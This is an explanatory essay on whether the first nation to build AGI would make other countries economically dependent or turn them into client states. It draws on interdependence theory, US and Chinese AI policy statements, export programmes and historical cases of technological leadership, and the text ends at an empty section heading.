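# Whether the First Nation to Build AGI Would Make Other Countries Economically Dependent

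## What does it mean to say that AGI would make other countries dependent?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people do, from writing software to drafting contracts and designing drugs. Nobody had built it by December 2026, though companies in the United States and China were trying. Economists, political scientists and writers on AI policy disagree about what would happen to other countries if one country built it first. Some expect that country to gain so much economic power that others would become its client states. Others answer that technology spreads, that trade benefits both sides and that other countries have leverage too. They disagree partly because "dependent" can mean being poorer than another country, needing something from it, or having to do what it wants.

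### AGI, and who was closest to it

Definitions of AGI differ in how much they demand. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It weights ten abilities equally and gives GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, a score of 57%. Doing essentially all intellectual work is a higher standard, because a national economy employs specialists such as patent lawyers, epidemiologists and chip designers, and most well-educated adults can't do their jobs. Neither standard requires physical work. AGI without robots could design a bridge but not pour the concrete, so any argument that AGI would run mines and factories depends on robots as well.

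A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models existing at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the term by capability, with no fixed threshold of size or training effort, so the standard rises as models improve. A country that next year matches this year's best model may still be behind. Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), anyone can then download the model and use or modify it without restriction. The developer has no practical way to take it back.

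By December 2026 the best models worked as largely autonomous agents, and American companies led Chinese companies by some months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that the Chinese lag might reach nine months. In September, Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, had quoted Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calling the gap "narrow and fragile". The American lead in compute was wider. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal put the American share of the world's AI-chip cluster performance in May 2025 at about 75% and China's at 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries.

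Most of the argument is about other countries, especially the middle powers, which are states such as Germany, Japan and India that have substantial economies and capable institutions but no frontier models of their own. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) describes them as having to govern models built elsewhere by companies they can neither license nor tax. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models there, though both companies' models fell short of the frontier in estimated training compute as of July 2026.

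### Richer, relied on, or in control

Three claims tend to travel together in this debate, and they need different evidence.

The wealth claim is that the leader would become much richer than other countries. Tom Davidson's argument that an economy with AGI could outgrow all the others is of this kind, and it could be entirely right without any country becoming dependent on another. Switzerland, for example, is far richer than most of the world but controls almost none of it. Likewise, if the leader used its AGI only at home, other countries would fall behind in relative terms, but their own farms, firms and ministries would go on as before.

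The reliance claim is that other countries would come to rely on the leader's AI so heavily that their banks, hospitals and tax offices would stop working without it. The supplier needn't be rich. Germany bought about half its natural gas from Russia in 2021, although Russia was much poorer.

The control claim holds that the leader could use that reliance to steer other governments' decisions about how to tax, whom to trade with and which side to take in a war, making those countries client states rather than just customers. A rich state can also gain influence by buying weapons, giving aid and acquiring foreign companies, but these are ordinary advantages of wealth that the leader would have even if no foreigner used its AI.

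### Sensitivity and vulnerability

*Power and Interdependence* (1977), by the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, distinguishes sensitivity from vulnerability, and that distinction is the most important one for this question. Sensitivity is the harm a disruption does before the affected country adjusts. Vulnerability is the harm that remains after the country has adjusted, for example by finding other suppliers or changing its policies. In the book's example, two countries each import 35% of their oil, but one can turn to domestic wells at moderate cost and the other has no wells. Both look equally exposed to a price rise, but the country without wells is much more vulnerable.

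In *Interdependence and power*, Baldwin (1980) argued that "dependence" in world affairs has mostly meant a relationship that would be costly to break. He argued that this cost should be counted as an opportunity cost, measured against the best available alternative. He traced the idea through Machiavelli, Montesquieu and Adam Smith, and found in the Oxford English Dictionary a seventeenth-century reference to "depending upon forraign Countries for Hemps", which were used to make ships' ropes.

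Baldwin drew on the economist Albert Hirschman, who observed in 1945 that a country's gain from trade and its dependence on trade are two aspects of the same thing. If trade stopped, the country would lose whatever trade had added to its well-being. Buyers of AGI would probably benefit from it, but that doesn't refute the reliance claim, because the more they benefited, the more they would have to lose.

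Suppose a country's yearly income is 100 without advanced AI and 130 with the leader's AGI. If the leader cuts off access, income first drops to 95, below where it started, because firms have let go of the people and routines that the AGI replaced. That fall of 35 is the country's sensitivity. Two years later the country is running on an open-weight model and income has recovered to 124, so its vulnerability is 6 a year, on top of what it lost in the meantime. If no such model existed and income recovered only to 100, its vulnerability would be 30 a year. The AGI was equally useful in both cases, but the second has a larger frontier premium, which is the gap in usefulness between the best AI systems and open or cheap alternatives.

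Measures of reliance can mislead because they don't show how easily a country could replace its suppliers. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) proposed measuring how far a nation independently controls its AI by the shares of its AI computing power and of its frontier models that come from sovereign sources. They compare AI with air power, where a nation that buys fighters it could not design and build will always rely on a foreign partner. Relying on a partner does little harm, though, if the nation can easily switch to another. A country that scored near zero on both measures but had three competing suppliers and a decent open-weight model to fall back on could be safer than one that scored a half and could not replace what it got from abroad. Baldwin made a similar point about the ratio of trade to national income, which in his terms measures openness rather than dependence.

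A country is economically dependent on another if it would lose far more than the other if their exchange stopped, and could not soon replace it. A client state is a formally independent state whose main policies another state can steer because of such dependence. Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, is close to being a client of Australia. Under a treaty of December 2024, Australia supports Nauru's budget, and Nauru needs Australia's agreement before it brings other countries into its security, banking or telecommunications. Hegemony is a broader kind of power, in which one state has a lasting ability to set the rules that other states follow. Australia can have something like a client without being a hegemon, and a hegemon may not need clients if most states find its rules tolerable.

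### Three hard cases

Almost all of Germany's computers and phones run on software from Microsoft, Apple or Google, so its dependence on foreign operating systems is almost total when measured by import share alone. If Microsoft stopped selling Windows, installed copies would keep working, though they would become less secure over the following months. Germany could also move most of the work to Linux, which anyone may copy, after a long and expensive migration. Germany is therefore quite sensitive but only moderately vulnerable. No American government is known to have steered German policy by threatening to withhold Windows, and it makes sense that Germany counts as a customer under the definitions. An important difference with AGI might be that frontier models usually run in the supplier's own data centres, so the work stops as soon as access ends.

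Canada is a harder case, because its trade with the United States meets the definition of economic dependence. In 2024 about three-quarters of Canada's goods exports went to the United States, while Canada took roughly a sixth of American goods exports, and the imbalance is far greater relative to the size of the two economies. Canadian firms could not quickly find other buyers for oil in a pipeline that runs south. The dependence has had consequences, as when Canada dropped a tax on digital services in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Yet Canada stayed out of the Iraq war in 2003 and kept trading with Cuba throughout the American embargo. Giving way on a tax, even humiliatingly, is much less serious than losing control over one's main policies. Canada seems to be a dependent country that isn't a client, which means that turning dependence into control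 is a further step that can fail.

Two countries can also need each other equally. Baldwin retells a story about this from Norman Angell, a British writer on war and trade. Two men are in a leaky boat, far from shore in a heavy sea, and both will drown unless one rows and the other bails. The rower threatens to throw the bailer overboard unless he bails harder, and the bailer points out that the rower would then drown too. Both men are extremely vulnerable, but neither is dependent in the lopsided sense. Angell concluded that force becomes less effective as mutual need grows. The story slightly overstates how well mutual need protects the bailer, because the only stakes in the boat are life and death. In ordinary bargaining over tariffs or licences, a state that can tolerate a loss for longer may still win concessions from one that needs it equally.

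### The argument as seven conditions

The full argument, that the first country to build AGI would make clients of the rest, needs seven things to be true:

1. One country gets there first.
2. Its lead is large and lasts.
3. AGI becomes an input that economies cannot do without.
4. No adequate substitute exists.
5. The state, and not only its companies, controls access.
6. Other countries lack counter-leverage.
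7. The leader chooses to use its power.

The wealth claim requires only conditions 1 and 2. Reliance on that one country also requires conditions 3 and 4. Conditions 5 and 6 give the leader the ability to steer other countries, and under condition 7 it uses that ability.

It is easy to overestimate the probability that a long chain of conditions like this one will hold. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding, given that those before it held, the whole chain would have about a 21% chance. That result depends on the assumed 80%, however. An enormous lead would make substitutes scarcer and counter-leverage weaker, so the later conditions might be close to certain once the early ones held. Conditions can also hold partially, which may leave a country somewhat dependent.

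If two countries reach AGI at about the same time, condition 1 fails, and others can rely on AGI without having to rely on either supplier in particular. Baldwin notes that, similarly, a country that grows richer by trading comes to depend on trade, though not necessarily on any particular partner. A worse possibility is that the two leaders divide the world and each has its own clients. Segal describes the AI world as already bipolar, and Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, sort states into "producer states" (the United States and China) and "dependent states" (everyone else, to varying degrees).

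Condition 2 requires a lead that is both large and lasting. If the lead is large but brief, the leader gets a windfall, but other countries can wait it out unless they have by then built so much around the leader's systems that switching would cost more than staying. If the lead lasts but is small, other countries still have AI that is nearly as good. Months are a poor measure of a lead's size, because being nine months behind matters little when models improve slowly and a great deal when they improve fast. The argument is strongest if AI speeds up its own development and the middle powers never catch up, a scenario Segal raises but does not endorse.

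If AGI turns out to be useful but not indispensable, condition 3 fails, and a country cut off from it carries on but grows more slowly. A technology also takes time to become indispensable, because firms have to rebuild their work around it before losing it can stop them. Woodward and Rogoyski report that when an American government order led to the withdrawal of two leading models in June 2026, businesses that had built them into production stopped mid-task. Firms that had never adopted the models did not face this disruption. Middle powers therefore face a tradeoff, because adopting AGI quickly leaves them exposed to being cut off, while adopting it slowly leaves them poorer than they need to be.

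A substitute can keep condition 4 from being met without being as good as the leader's AGI. It only has to be good enough that other countries wouldn't obey the leader to get something better. Countries may not develop a substitute until they feel threatened. The United States long kept the ability to deny others the signal from its GPS navigation satellites, and Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility alone led friends and rivals to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite systems (Galileo in Europe, GLONASS in Russia and BeiDou in China). In AI, many developers could already supply a substitute. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American frontier developers and a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. But even an open-weight model needs chips to run on, so a leader that controlled the supply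 of compute could restrict the substitute too.

The fifth condition, that the government can direct its AI companies, is easy to overlook because people say "America" when they mean a handful of companies. Segal reports that American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while Washington put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. He sees little question that the Communist Party is in command in China. If a government could not direct its companies, other countries would depend on the companies instead. That might not be gentler, since Segal warns that a firm could cut off a weak state in a quarrel over taxes or content rules. But a firm mostly wants to be paid, and has less use for another country's vote at the United Nations. The June 2026 order suggests that Washington can cut off foreign access when it wants to.

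In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) distinguishes commercial AGI, sold as a product, from state-grade AGI, which governments would hold for defence and intelligence. He expects the two to differ in design as well as in use. Only commercial AGI could make other countries economically dependent, because a secret military system might frighten them but they would not be using it.

Condition 6 fails if other countries have counter-leverage, because both sides then depend on each other, as Angell described. That leverage need not involve AI. A state that supplies a machine, mineral or market that the leader cannot replace can answer a threat with a threat. The leader might use AGI to escape this dependence by learning to make those things itself, though for most of them it would also need robots and a good deal of time.

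The leader might also be able to steer other countries but choose not to. Theories of hegemony disagree about how likely such restraint is. The other countries would still be client states under the definition, which requires only that the leader be able to steer them. The restraint would matter to them, at least for a while. But governments may drop policies they expect the leader to punish, even if no one has threatened them, and a leader that holds back under one president may not under the next.

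## What do governments mean when they call AI leadership "dominance"?

American officials have called their goal in AI "dominance" since January 2025, but none of their main policy documents defines the word. A country can dominate a technology by having the best version of it, or a market by selling to most of the buyers, without controlling other governments. The control claim is true only if the leader also gains that control. Whether Washington wants it bears on the seventh condition, that the leader chooses to use its power.

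### What American officials have written

On 23 January 2025, three days into his second term, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Its stated purposes were human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. "Dominance" occurs once in the order, while "leadership" or "leader" occurs four times, counting the title, and nothing in the text suggests that Trump's staff meant different things by these terms. The order's requirements were all domestic. Officials had to review what agencies had done under President Biden's AI order, and they had 180 days to write an action plan.

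That plan, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), came out on 23 July. Its best-known line is in an epigraph from Trump, who argues that national security requires America to have "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". He wrote the sentence in March in a letter about science policy to his science adviser, Michael Kratsios. The epigraph omits the letter's references to quantum computing and advanced nuclear technology, marking the cut with an ellipsis.

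Kratsios signed the plan's introduction with David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, and Marco Rubio, the national security adviser. "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", they write, and will also gain economically and militarily. Being able to set standards for the whole world would be a form of hegemony, though it wouldn't necessarily make any country a client state.

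On the same day Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025). A stack is everything that goes into an AI service, from chips to applications. Trump wanted the world to adopt American technologies, standards and "governance models" to strengthen relations with allies and "secure our continued technological dominance". He also made it policy to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". The action plan has a similar line about stopping rivals from making America's allies dependent. The plan evidently recognizes that a supplier of AI could gain power over its customers, but neither document discusses dependence on the United States.

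The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026) comes closest of the official texts to the wealth claim. The title refers to the period when industrialising countries grew faster than the rest. The council, which advises the president, credits the administration with "establishing global dominance through technology exports" and asks whether AI should lead to a second Great Divergence. It doesn't answer the question because it considers AI's future impact uncertain, and looks instead at what people can already measure.

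Its measurements give the reliance claim mixed support. Private investors put over $470 billion into American AI between 2013 and 2024, against roughly $50 billion in the whole European Union. Use is spread far more widely than investment, and middle-income economies accounted for half of it in 2024. The council also quotes a Microsoft finding that only seven countries had a model among the top 200, and that the last of them, Israel, was just 11 months behind the United States. The reliance claim would predict that a few countries own the technology and most countries use it, but a lag of 11 months suggests that substitutes weren't bad, at least in 2025.

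The council describes AGI as "generally outside the scope of our current analysis". It cites the economist Robin Hanson, who argued in 2001 that machines able to do every human task would produce growth of around 45% a year, but confines its own analysis to narrower systems. When the council writes about "dominance", it is referring to sales of chips, cloud services and present-day models. Its report is therefore not evidence that the American government expects AGI to impoverish other countries or make them dependent.

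In autumn 2026 the American vocabulary changed again. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported on 29 September that Trump had made "Super Intelligence", or SI, the government's preferred term for AI in general. His science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Researchers normally use the word for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, so recent American statements are easy to misread. In November the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, called the United States "the global leader in trusted SI research, development, and innovation" when companies such as Salesforce were chosen to sell business software and cloud services abroad.

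The most recent statement is Trump's own, from 4 December, and is about AI's name. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Trump said, "It's not artificial, it's super". He added that it might sometimes be "too super" and called for a little care.

### What Russian and Chinese leaders have said

Vladimir Putin made the best-known statement of the strong claim on 1 September 2017, when he told Russian students that whoever became the leader in AI would become "the ruler of the world". He also said that it would be very undesirable for anyone to gain a monopoly, and that if Russia led, it would share its knowledge with the world, as it did with nuclear technology. People who quote him usually leave out these later remarks.

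The nuclear comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because sharing a technology can also create dependence. Russia shares nuclear technology with Turkey by financing, building and owning the Akkuyu power plant, which a Russian state company operates. The plant should eventually supply about a tenth of Turkey's electricity.

Chinese leaders describe AI as something for everyone. In October 2023 Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". In July 2025, three days after Trump's action plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang warned in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. In November 2025 Xi told Asian and Pacific leaders that such a body could make AI a "public good for the international community".

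China's own plans are more competitive. In 2017, its State Council set a goal for the country to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In October 2025, between Li's speech and Xi's, Beijing announced export controls on rare earths that covered some goods made in other countries, though it soon suspended them for a year. A country that is behind has good reason to speak against monopolies, and it isn't clear that Chinese leaders would keep doing so if China were ahead.

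### Four ways to read the American word

The reading closest to the control claim is that Washington plans to make other countries dependent. The clearest example is *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House. The institute argues that the plan treats the rest of the world as a market that will take AI services "top to toe" from either the United States or China. It thinks the American offer would tie partners into "dependent tech ecosystems", much as Microsoft Office did with office software.

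Chatham House uses "dependent" to describe the likely result, but no American official uses the word that way. The institute's example is Microsoft Office, which is inconvenient to give up, but neither Office nor Windows has made Germany a client state of the United States. So the argument is good support for the claim that other countries would rely on the leader's AI, but only slight support for the claim that the leader would control them, which "dependent" also suggests.

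Some people who want American AI to spread dislike the word for the same reason. *Noteworthy* (2025) is a line-by-line commentary on the action plan by staff of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In it, Vivek Chilukuri saw a tension between publicly calling for dominance and wanting allies to build on American technology. He wrote that foreign governments were already anxious about relying on American cloud providers and feared that Washington would use its leverage in digital matters as it had in trade. He thought partnerships that protected their sovereignty would be "more effective than expecting outright dependence". He wanted those partnerships to pull foreign capitals "into America's orbit", and he thought talk of dominance made this harder.

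There were signs that he was right. Scott (2025) reported in *Washington's Quest for AI Dominance* that even close allies were reconsidering their options and that foreign officials talked openly of decoupling from the United States on AI. The European Union had announced billions of euros for its own AI, Japan and Australia had proposed support for local firms, and the American push had led countries such as South Africa and Indonesia to take a renewed interest in China. Trade threats and quarrels over Ukraine contributed to this, so it can't all be attributed to the word "dominance". But if talk of dominance leads other countries to pay for substitutes, the fourth condition, that no adequate substitute exists, becomes less likely to hold.

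A second interpretation is commercial, with dominance meaning roughly the largest share of the market. The best evidence for it comes from Kratsios, who, according to Scott, told Asian digital ministers in August 2025 that "American AI is open for business" and "We are ready to make deals". Janet Egan of CNAS contrasts the plan with the approach of the Biden administration, which in January 2025 proposed worldwide limits on access to advanced chips and provoked a backlash among allies. Trump dropped those limits and set out to promote American technology abroad. The change was generous to most buyers, but it also makes reliance more likely, because a country can't come to rely on chips that it isn't allowed to buy.

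Others take the aim to be defensive, with China as the rival to keep out. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, describes the policy as a race with China and says the administration treats AI dominance as a foundation of national security. American officials mostly talk this way too. "This is a race America has to win", David Fogel of the Commerce Department said in July 2026 (IANS, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). The defensive reading explains why the documents express concern about other countries' dependence on adversaries, but not why the United States should need dominance, since several strong democratic suppliers would keep China out just as well.

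The word may also be meant mainly for Americans. Trump has a National Energy Dominance Council, and the Council of Economic Advisers writes of "energy dominance" a few pages from "AI dominance", so the term is partly the administration's usual wording. Within days of the action plan's release, the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collected praise from American trade groups, including one that commended Trump for "securing America's dominance". Chatham House observes that talk of a race helps technology companies lobby against state and federal regulation, though it doesn't see the whole plan as meant mainly for Americans. Trump's speech at the launch also addressed a domestic audience when he asked for patriotism and national loyalty in Silicon Valley.

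### What the policies show

One official could hold all four views at once, but each would lead to different behaviour. A government that cared only about keeping China out would be happy for France to use French models. A government that wanted market share would press France to buy American models, and would like to sell to China too. A government seeking dependence would focus more on how hard it would be for customers to leave and who could switch the service off. If the talk of dominance was meant for voters and donors, the government would do little abroad.

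Under the export order, groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages that combine hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described early delays and confusion in the programme. Applications opened in April 2026, and Commerce received 78, about three times as many as it had expected. On 16 November it chose the first 33 groups. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments from a "menu", and that the chosen packages get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing.

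Bundling is the best evidence for reading "dominance" as making other countries dependent. A ministry that buys its chips, cloud services, models and applications from one group of companies would have to replace all four if the relationship broke down, and some of them may not work with another supplier's parts. The US order on AI exports also requires each group to explain who will build, own and operate the data centres. If an American company will do all three, the arrangement starts to resemble Akkuyu, the Turkish nuclear plant that Russia's Rosatom is building and will own and operate.

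Other features fit a sales drive better. The order does not require buyers to take only American products or forbid them to keep a second supplier. From 30 November 2026, according to Stan, companies could apply for support on single deals without offering the full stack. A government that wanted more sales would drop the full-stack requirement quickly, but one intent on dependence would be unlikely to, because that requirement creates most of the dependence. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urged the administration to run the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway, which suggests that it was not already a careful scheme for acquiring clients.

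The programme goes beyond defence, since the export order has the State Department study foreign regulations, including those of allies, that may make American products less competitive. Washington has also recruited dozens of sellers and assigned diplomats to help them, so the programme is more than talk for a domestic audience, although William Kimmitt, a Commerce under secretary, did include "high-value U.S. jobs" among its purposes in a Department of Commerce statement. By early December it was too soon to tell how many foreign governments would buy.

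Support for open-weight models is the hardest of the policies to reconcile with an intention to make other countries dependent, because the US government cannot take back a model once it is published. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio recommend open models because startups can use them without depending on the developer of a closed one. Chatham House was surprised by this part of the plan and thought it might let countries such as Britain build on American models without offending Washington.

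Both the commercial and the defensive readings can explain the plan's support for open models. The plan's signatories write that open models could become global standards and therefore have "geostrategic value". Caleb Withers of CNAS gives a more immediate motive, that Chinese open models were then ahead of American ones in both capability and use. Giving away American models makes sense if Chinese developers are winning the market by giving away theirs.

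The plan's commitment to open models was limited, however. It leaves the decision to publish a model with its developer. Its recommended actions would mostly help American startups and academics get computing power, and none involves publishing a frontier model. Chinese developers still had the best open-weight models in December 2026. A free model also needs chips to run, and in most places those chips are American. Chatham House suspects that the plan's writers assume partners lack the capital, infrastructure and talent to use open models on a large scale. If so, Washington gives up little leverage by supporting them.

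Restrictions on exporting advanced chips are mostly aimed at China and are the strongest evidence for the defensive reading. The action plan recommends using location-verification features on chips to check that they are not in "countries of concern". At least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's AI processors were smuggled into China in the three months after Trump tightened the rules, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Chatham House. On 16 November 2026, the day Commerce named its export groups, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported a new rule from the department. The rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five additional countries. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) presents the rule as closing a gap in the existing controls.

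Even so, keeping chips from China requires influencing what America's allies sell. The plan calls for allies to adopt American controls and not to "backfill", which means selling China what American firms may not. If allies do backfill, the plan recommends secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American law to some goods made abroad with American technology. Jeffrey Bean of the think tank ORF America expected partner countries to welcome the export packages, but he also noted that the plan would compel them to align with American controls. Although its purpose is defensive, this pressure is a limited version of what the control claim describes, because an ally's trade with China is one of its main policies.

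The United States also pressured allies over technology before its officials used the word "dominance." Scott recalls that Biden's officials pressed the Netherlands and Japan hard to restrict exports of chipmaking machines, and that Trump in his first term pushed allies to give up contracts with the Chinese company Huawei. Biden's officials spoke of leadership and partnership, but the pressure might have felt the same to Dutch exporters.

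Washington's treatment of China itself has been less consistent than a purely defensive policy would be. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips there if the American government received 25% of the revenue. Lutnick had given the reasoning for an earlier and weaker chip on the television channel CNBC that July, when he said the idea was to sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". This is the plainest statement by a senior American official that sales are supposed to create dependence. He was talking about America's main rival, though, and it doesn't follow that he wanted the same for Germany or Japan. (It would be odd if he wanted less market share there.)

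In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership on the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The name recalls the *Pax Romana* and *Pax Americana*, periods of peace under one dominant power. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, its members range from makers of semiconductor equipment, such as Japan, to investors in data centres, such as Qatar. One of the State Department's stated aims is to "reduce coercive dependencies", by which it mainly means dependence on China. By July 2026, IANS reports, the administration had also signed more than 28 agreements on critical minerals, partly to move supply away from Chinese control. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) describes a State Department programme, launched in August, to speed trade in AI-related materials.

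This is good evidence for the defensive reading, and some evidence that the United States doesn't plan to make everyone dependent. It formed the partnership because it can't build advanced AI without Japanese equipment, and a country that supplies something irreplaceable is hard to turn into a client. The terms may still be unequal. A member that sells one kind of machine to American AI companies and buys most of its AI from them could easily end up needing the United States more than the United States needs it.

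The Council of Economic Advisers also links the growth of Pax Silica's members to their shared, forward-looking view of technology, but its figures don't support this. The Council says it is "not surprising" that members grew by 2.5% a year on average between late 2022 and late 2025, against 1.1% for the G7 group of rich democracies. The partnership didn't exist until that period was over, its members include fast-growing economies that would have raised the average anyway, and Japan belongs to both groups.

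Trade deals are the clearest example of governments combining sales with pressure. The council reports that the European Union "specifically committed" to buying $40 billion of American AI chips, though the joint statement of August 2025 uses the weaker word "intends". The pledge was part of a bargain over American tariffs, in which Europe also said it intended to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. Washington therefore used access to its market both to win chip sales and to influence European rules. Europe needed the chips in any case, so it is hard to say how much it conceded.

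The policies best fit a drive for market share whose main strategic purpose is to exclude China. There is much less evidence of a plan to turn allies into client states, though officials have repeatedly used allies' need for American markets and technology to get them to follow US policy on China.

### What words can't show about intent

The word "dominance" by itself is very weak evidence that American officials want to make other countries their clients, since they also use it about natural gas. Suppose a reader initially sees a 30% chance that officials want this, and that officials would use the word with a probability of 90% if they did and 80% if they didn't. Reading it should then raise the reader's estimate to about 33%. These numbers are invented, but the word could only be strong evidence if officials without such a plan would rarely use it.

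Official silence is weak evidence for a similar reason. Officials who wanted to make other countries dependent would be foolish to say so, because those countries would look for other suppliers. So the lack of any official statement about making allies dependent on the United States doesn't prove much, and neither does Beijing's talk of public goods. Putin's remark is limited as evidence for a different reason. Russia had no frontier AI in 2017 and has none now, so he has had no chance to act on whatever he wanted.

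The United States also probably doesn't have a single intention. Kratsios wants deals, while Rubio has alliances to manage. One Commerce Department office promotes chips and another restricts them. A later president could inherit other countries' reliance on American AI and have quite different ideas about how to use it. The contracts would be better evidence, particularly whether they let a customer move its data and work to another supplier, and whether they let an American operator suspend the service on Washington's orders. Officials' behavior in an actual dispute would be more informative still, and the June 2026 order that cut off two leading models is stronger evidence than any speech.

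Most of the argument holds even if no government intends to make other countries dependent. German offices came to rely on Windows because Microsoft wanted to sell software, and no official in Washington set out to make that happen. A successful campaign for market share in AGI could create the same reliance on a far larger scale and satisfy the third condition, that economies can't do without AGI, even if everyone involved was thinking about revenue.

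## What happened when one country led earlier technological revolutions?

Britain held a large technological lead during the first industrial revolution, and the United States held one when it led the world economy after 1945. Political scientists have mostly studied these leads to explain how the leader became rich and powerful. But the reliance and control claims are about the followers, and a theory of why Britain overtook France doesn't necessarily explain what happened to India.

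### Two theories of technological leadership

Leading-sector theory holds that a country gets ahead by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries, such as cotton textiles around 1800 or chemicals around 1900. The country's firms earn monopoly profits while nobody else can make the new products. *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024) quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who describes the source of power as "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". The advantage comes early and fades as other countries learn to copy. If AGI works this way, it matters a great deal which country builds it first and how well that country keeps the secret.

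Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks this theory emphasizes the wrong stage. In his doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding, 2021), and a 2024 book, he argues that the winner is the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy. A general-purpose technology is one, such as electricity, that raises productivity in most sectors after a long period of adoption.

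Factories show why adoption takes so long. In a nineteenth-century factory, one large steam engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with an electric motor changed little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. These changes also required power stations, new machine designs and people who understood them. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024) reports that the electrical generator existed in 1871, but industry did not electrify widely until decades later.

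Ding thinks the main bottleneck is people, and that a country needs many competent engineers more than a few geniuses. He calls the education and training systems that produce these engineers "skill infrastructure". He would therefore expect the leading country to be the one whose dentists, hauliers and town councils use AI the most, whereas under leading-sector theory it would be the country with the best AI laboratory.

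### Ding's evidence

Ding's first case is Britain, which pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands between about 1780 and 1840. Cotton output rose quickly after the invention of the spinning jenny and the water frame, but Wellisz reports that textiles accounted for only a small part of the later growth in productivity and income per person. National productivity began to grow rapidly decades after these inventions, as iron machinery and the factory system spread across trades. Britain had inventors like James Watt, but Ding told Schneider in *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that historians have found its real advantage in the technical literacy of ordinary mechanics and machinists. He explained to ECIPE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, that he asks how technology made Britain the economic leader, if technology was the cause, so he doesn't offer this as a full account of Britain's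 rise.

Between 1870 and 1914, the United States overtook Britain in productivity as well as size. Germany had more impressive laboratories and led the world in chemicals, which should have made it the main challenger according to leading-sector theory. Ding credits America's success to interchangeable manufacturing, in which machine tools cut parts so uniformly that one could replace another. American firms used the method to make sewing machines, bicycles and many other goods, and land-grant universities trained mechanical engineers nationwide. Ding told The GW Hatchet, his university's student newspaper, that even in chemistry, German universities dominated research but didn't turn it into chemical engineering.

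His third case is a change of leadership that didn't happen. In the 1980s Japanese firms led in consumer electronics and important kinds of chips, and a poll found more Americans worried about Japan than about the Soviet threat. But Japanese productivity stalled at about 90% of the American level. Ding's best evidence, given in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, is that Japan's productivity growth kept pace with America's in industries that made computers and communications equipment but fell far behind in industries that used them heavily. He blames a shortage of software engineers, because Japan's centralised universities were slow to create new courses and the country took in few foreigners.

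The Japanese case doesn't perfectly distinguish between the two theories. By the 1990s Intel and Microsoft controlled the most profitable parts of the personal computer, so the United States led in a new industry as well as in using its products. Ding also accepts that fiscal and monetary policy contributed to Japan's stagnation.

Ding's book has only three case studies, so he added a statistical test to see whether the theory holds beyond the great powers. Countries with broader training in software engineering tended to adopt computers more widely, which supports the link from skills to adoption. The test can't show that adoption makes a country the leading power, since most countries in such a sample were never contenders. Rich countries can also afford more computer science departments and more computers, so the result depends on how well the test adjusts for income.

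### What his critics said

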